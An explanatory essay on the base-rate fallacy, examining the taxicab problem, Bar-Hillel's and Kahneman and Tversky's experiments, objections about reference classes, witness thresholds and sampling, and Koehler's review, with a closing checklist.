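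Out of 100 such cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness calls 12 of those 15 Blue. He also calls 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Blue, or 41%, really are Blue. Textbooks such as *Base Rates, Priors, and Bayes Rule* give this answer.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem, with the colours swapped, to 52 people. Most participants in the wider study were applicants sitting a university entrance exam, so they had a reason to try hard. The median answer among the 52 was 80%, which 36% of them gave exactly, and only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. The typical answer stayed at the witness's accuracy when researchers reordered the information, changed the base rate to 60% or 50%, or replaced the percentages with words such as "most".

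The witness's 80% accuracy is over all cabs, so it doesn't follow that he is 80% likely to be right about this one. He is right 68 times out of 71 when he says "Green" but only 12 times out of 29 when he says "Blue".

### When a base rate seems relevant

In an experiment by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, people chose among written arguments about which information mattered, and half chose the argument that only the witness's testimony mattered, even though the correct argument was one of the options. Bar-Hillel concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the most relevant item dominate, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. She didn't think people were careless or unable to combine two pieces of information.

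The published version of this work, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments*, gives two things that make information seem relevant. It can describe a smaller set that contains the case, or it can suggest a cause. Bar-Hillel tested the idea by changing the story while keeping the arithmetic almost the same:

| Problem | People | Base rate | Other information | Bayes' rule | Median answer |
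|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 52 | 15% of cabs belong to the company | A witness who is right 80% of the time names it | 41% | 80% |
| Suicide | 37 | 20% of young adults are single | Single people have three times the suicide rate | 43% | 75% |
| Motor | 39 | Motor B caused 15% of past breakdowns | A device that is right 80% of the time points to B | 41% | 40% |
| Intercom | 35 | 15% of cabs belong to the company | The victim heard an intercom, which 80% of its cabs have and 20% of its rival's | 41% | 48% |

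In the motor problem, the base rate is causally relevant because it suggests that motor A is in worse condition. In the intercom problem, the new information is purely statistical, like the base rate. In both problems, people seemed to combine the base rate with the new information.

The results were less tidy than the medians suggest. Answers to the motor problem varied widely, and few people can have calculated anything. Across seven problems of these two kinds, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, but the most common answer was still 80%. Bar-Hillel also had no general theory of what makes information seem relevant, so it is easier to explain a result with this account than to predict one.

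Tversky and Kahneman (1977), in *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, also found that people generally ignore base rates unless they can interpret them as causes. Thinking about causes seems to affect other probability judgements too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 175 people whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally probable if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, but 106 people chose the first, which follows the direction of inheritance.

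A wrong answer can come from mistakes other than base-rate neglect. When one witness with 80% accuracy and another with 70% both named the rarer company, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, halfway between the two. If the witnesses' errors are independent, the correct answer is 62%, and leaving out the base rate gives 90%. These people left out the base rate, but they also averaged the two accuracies, even though two agreeing witnesses are stronger evidence than either alone, and the two mistakes partly cancelled.

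### Cabs in the city and cabs in accidents

The 15% is a proportion of the city's cabs, but the question is about a cab in a night-time accident. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this objection to the cab problem in 1983. If Blue cabs work mostly at night, or have worse drivers, their share of night-time accidents could be much higher than 15%.

This affects how to read the evidence that people use base rates more when they suggest a cause. In another version of the problem, Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents, and people give the base rate more weight. The two versions don't give the same information, although LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* calls it "literally the same". One figure counts cabs and the other counts accidents, and accidents are the better reference class for a cab in an accident. The base rate in the motor problem also counts breakdowns, which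 are what the question is about. So people may have given these figures more weight partly because they came from better reference classes, not only because they suggested a cause. This can't explain the intercom problem, where the base rate was still a share of the city's cabs.

The objection raises the answer to 68% if each Blue cab has three times as many accidents as a Green one, because Blue cabs then have 35% of the accidents. To justify an answer of 80%, Blue cabs must have half of all accidents, or about 5.7 times as many per cab as Green ones, and nothing in the story suggests that they do.

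Suppose we don't know the accident rates and think it equally likely that Blue cabs have 35% of the accidents or, if they are three times *safer*, 5.6%. The average is 20%, which makes the probability after the report 50%. So uncertainty about accident rates is a fair reason to answer 50% instead of 41%, but not to answer 80%.

Bar-Hillel noticed a similar problem with location. If we knew each company's share of the cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, it would seem right to use that figure and ignore the city-wide one. But if the local figure is only an estimate, we should still take the city-wide figure into account. This is the same as the tannery problem, and shrinkage is a reasonable answer to it.

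### A witness who expects Green cabs

The textbook answer also assumes that the witness's error rates are the same on the street as in the court's test. In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum used signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from unclear impressions, to argue that a witness's error rates can change with the population, as those of medical tests can.

In this model, each cab gives the witness an impression of blueness, which varies from one sighting to the next. Blue cabs look bluer on average, but the impressions for the two colours overlap. The witness says "Blue" when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between their centres gives 80% accuracy for both colours, the centres are 1.68 standard deviations apart.

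Halfway is the best threshold if half of the cabs in the test were Blue. But a witness who knows that most cabs in the city are Green will make fewer mistakes if he demands a stronger impression before he says "Blue". Here are the results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Calls a Blue cab "Blue" | Calls a Green cab "Blue" | Probability that the cab was Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 20% | 41% |
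| Says "Blue" for 15% of all cabs | 59% | 7% | 59% |
| Fewest mistakes overall | 43% | 3% | 71% |

So 71% can be a correct answer to the cab problem that fully includes the 15% base rate. The witness has already taken the base rate into account, which makes his rare reports of "Blue" more convincing.

Birnbaum's argument probably doesn't vindicate people who answer 80%. It depends partly on the wording of the problem. In the version in *Base Rates, Priors, and Bayes Rule*, the court tests the witness under the same circumstances as on the night of the accident. If those include the mix of cabs, his error rates already reflect it and 41% is still the right answer. Bar-Hillel's version mentions only night-time visibility, which leaves more room for Birnbaum's argument. But people also ignored the base rate in the suicide problem, which has no witness. In an earlier experiment by Max Hammerton,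 people answered a similar question that gave no base rate and didn't seem to notice it was missing.

### Who picked the case

Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the descriptions were drawn at random, but they showed everyone the same five, including one they had written to be uninformative, so a participant who doubted the random draw was right.

Suppose a participant thinks that the experimenters wanted some engineers and some lawyers, and picked each profession with equal probability whatever the mix in the hundred. Then the proper prior and the proper answer for Dick are 50% in both groups, which is what people said. This assumption is also consistent with their answers of 30% and 70% for the person without a description, since nobody had to write or choose a description in that case.

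Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, tested this by having participants draw the descriptions themselves, so that they could see the draw was random. Their answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to what representativeness predicts, which is good evidence that doubts about the sampling explain part of the original result. Such doubts explain the Tom W. answers less easily, because there the base rates were the participants' own background knowledge about students, and they had little faith in the test.

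Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, makes the more radical objection that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory. If probabilities are frequencies, a single cab has no probability of being Blue, so no answer can be wrong. The objection seems much weaker when the case really was drawn at random, because even a strict frequentist can then use the base rate as a prior, as Mayo said of the disease test.

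### Permitted or required

When a case isn't drawn at random, we may be permitted to use a base rate as the prior without being required to, a distinction Levi thought Koehler had neglected. In the cab problem, using the 15% base rate seems only permitted, so someone who starts from 25% has made a different judgement but not a mistake.

Levi also thought that Koehler had overlooked indeterminate probabilities, where the evidence supports a range rather than a single number. If the prior could be anything from 5% to 35%, the witness's report makes the probability that the cab was Blue anything from 17% to 68%. Many answers that experimenters would count as wrong fall inside that range, but 80% is outside it.

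People may choose a prior that differs from the base rate, but they must do so consistently. If the typical answer is 80% whether 15% or 50% of the cabs are Blue, it is hard to believe that people considered the base rate and chose their own prior. Kahneman and Tversky's design is strong because it tests whether answers change when the base rate does. Even so, an unchanged answer suggests neglect only if people believe that the new base rate applies to the case.

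### Koehler's review and later work

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed this literature and concluded that researchers had overstated the fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they learn them from experience, when the problem states them as frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual.

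Koehler's second conclusion is that an experimenter can't simply put the stated rate into Bayes' rule and mark every other answer wrong, because a prior need not be the base rate. The experimenter also has to check the rule's assumptions and ask what the participants assumed and wanted. People can sometimes safely ignore a base rate because the other information already contains it, as with the witness who demands a stronger impression of blueness, although we still need to know his error rates to interpret what he says.

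Both sides can cite the engineer and lawyer study, because the five-point gap wasn't zero, as Koehler says, but should have been several times larger, as Kahneman and Tversky say. The reply *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) accepts much of Koehler's criticism but defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. That seems reasonable, since we can't say that someone used a base rate too little without a standard for how much is enough. In *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, Koehler reported that the commentators agreed that simple conclusions about a general fallacy were inappropriate.

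*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that the base-rate fallacy depends on experiments that label one fact "base rate" and another "individuating". A family doctor gets facts without these labels. A patient's age could be evidence about her, or it could define a class of patients with its own base rate.

Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, describes choosing a reference class for himself before an HIV test. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test was positive for 99% of men with it and 0.5% of men without it. Among 10,000 men, 2 have the virus and test positive, and about 50 without it also test positive, so a positive result means a 4% chance of infection. But he belonged to several classes with different rates. In a class with ten times the rate, the same result would mean a 28% chance.

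Counts like these also help other people reason. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that about half of participants reached the exact Bayesian answer when the problem gave counts. Counts make the calculation easier, because the answer is just 2 out of 52, and they show which set everyone belongs to. But someone who can read the answer from counts may not know how to combine a separate base rate with a test's accuracy.

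A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower average success rates. About 4% of people solved such problems when the information was given as probabilities, and 24% when it was given as counts. So presentation makes a large difference, but most people failed even with counts.

The objections about sampling don't apply to an experiment that the economists Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel published in 2024, because a computer drew the cases at random. As in the cab problem, the base rate was 15% and the signal was right 80% of the time. Many participants neglected the base rate, and they learned surprisingly little from many rounds of feedback. Participants who never received the two percentages, and had to learn from the outcomes alone, ended up closer to the right answer, which fits Koehler's point about learning from experience. The experiment is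 strong evidence that some neglect is real, because the reference class was clear and the base rate was the right prior.

### Before calling an answer a fallacy

1. What does the stated rate count? If it counts cabs and the question is about accidents, ask how different the two shares could plausibly be.
2. How did this case come up? If someone chose it, or the person had good reason to think so, the rate may not apply to it.
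3. Did the error rates come from a set with the same mix of cases?
4. What else did the person know about the case?
5. Which prior would make the answer correct? Divide the odds in the answer by the likelihood ratio. In the cab problem, an answer of 60% implies a prior of 27%, which someone could defend, and 80% implies 50%.
6. Does the answer change when the base rate does? Someone who gives the same answer for 15% and 50%, and accepts that both figures apply to the case, has neglected the base rate whatever the right prior was.
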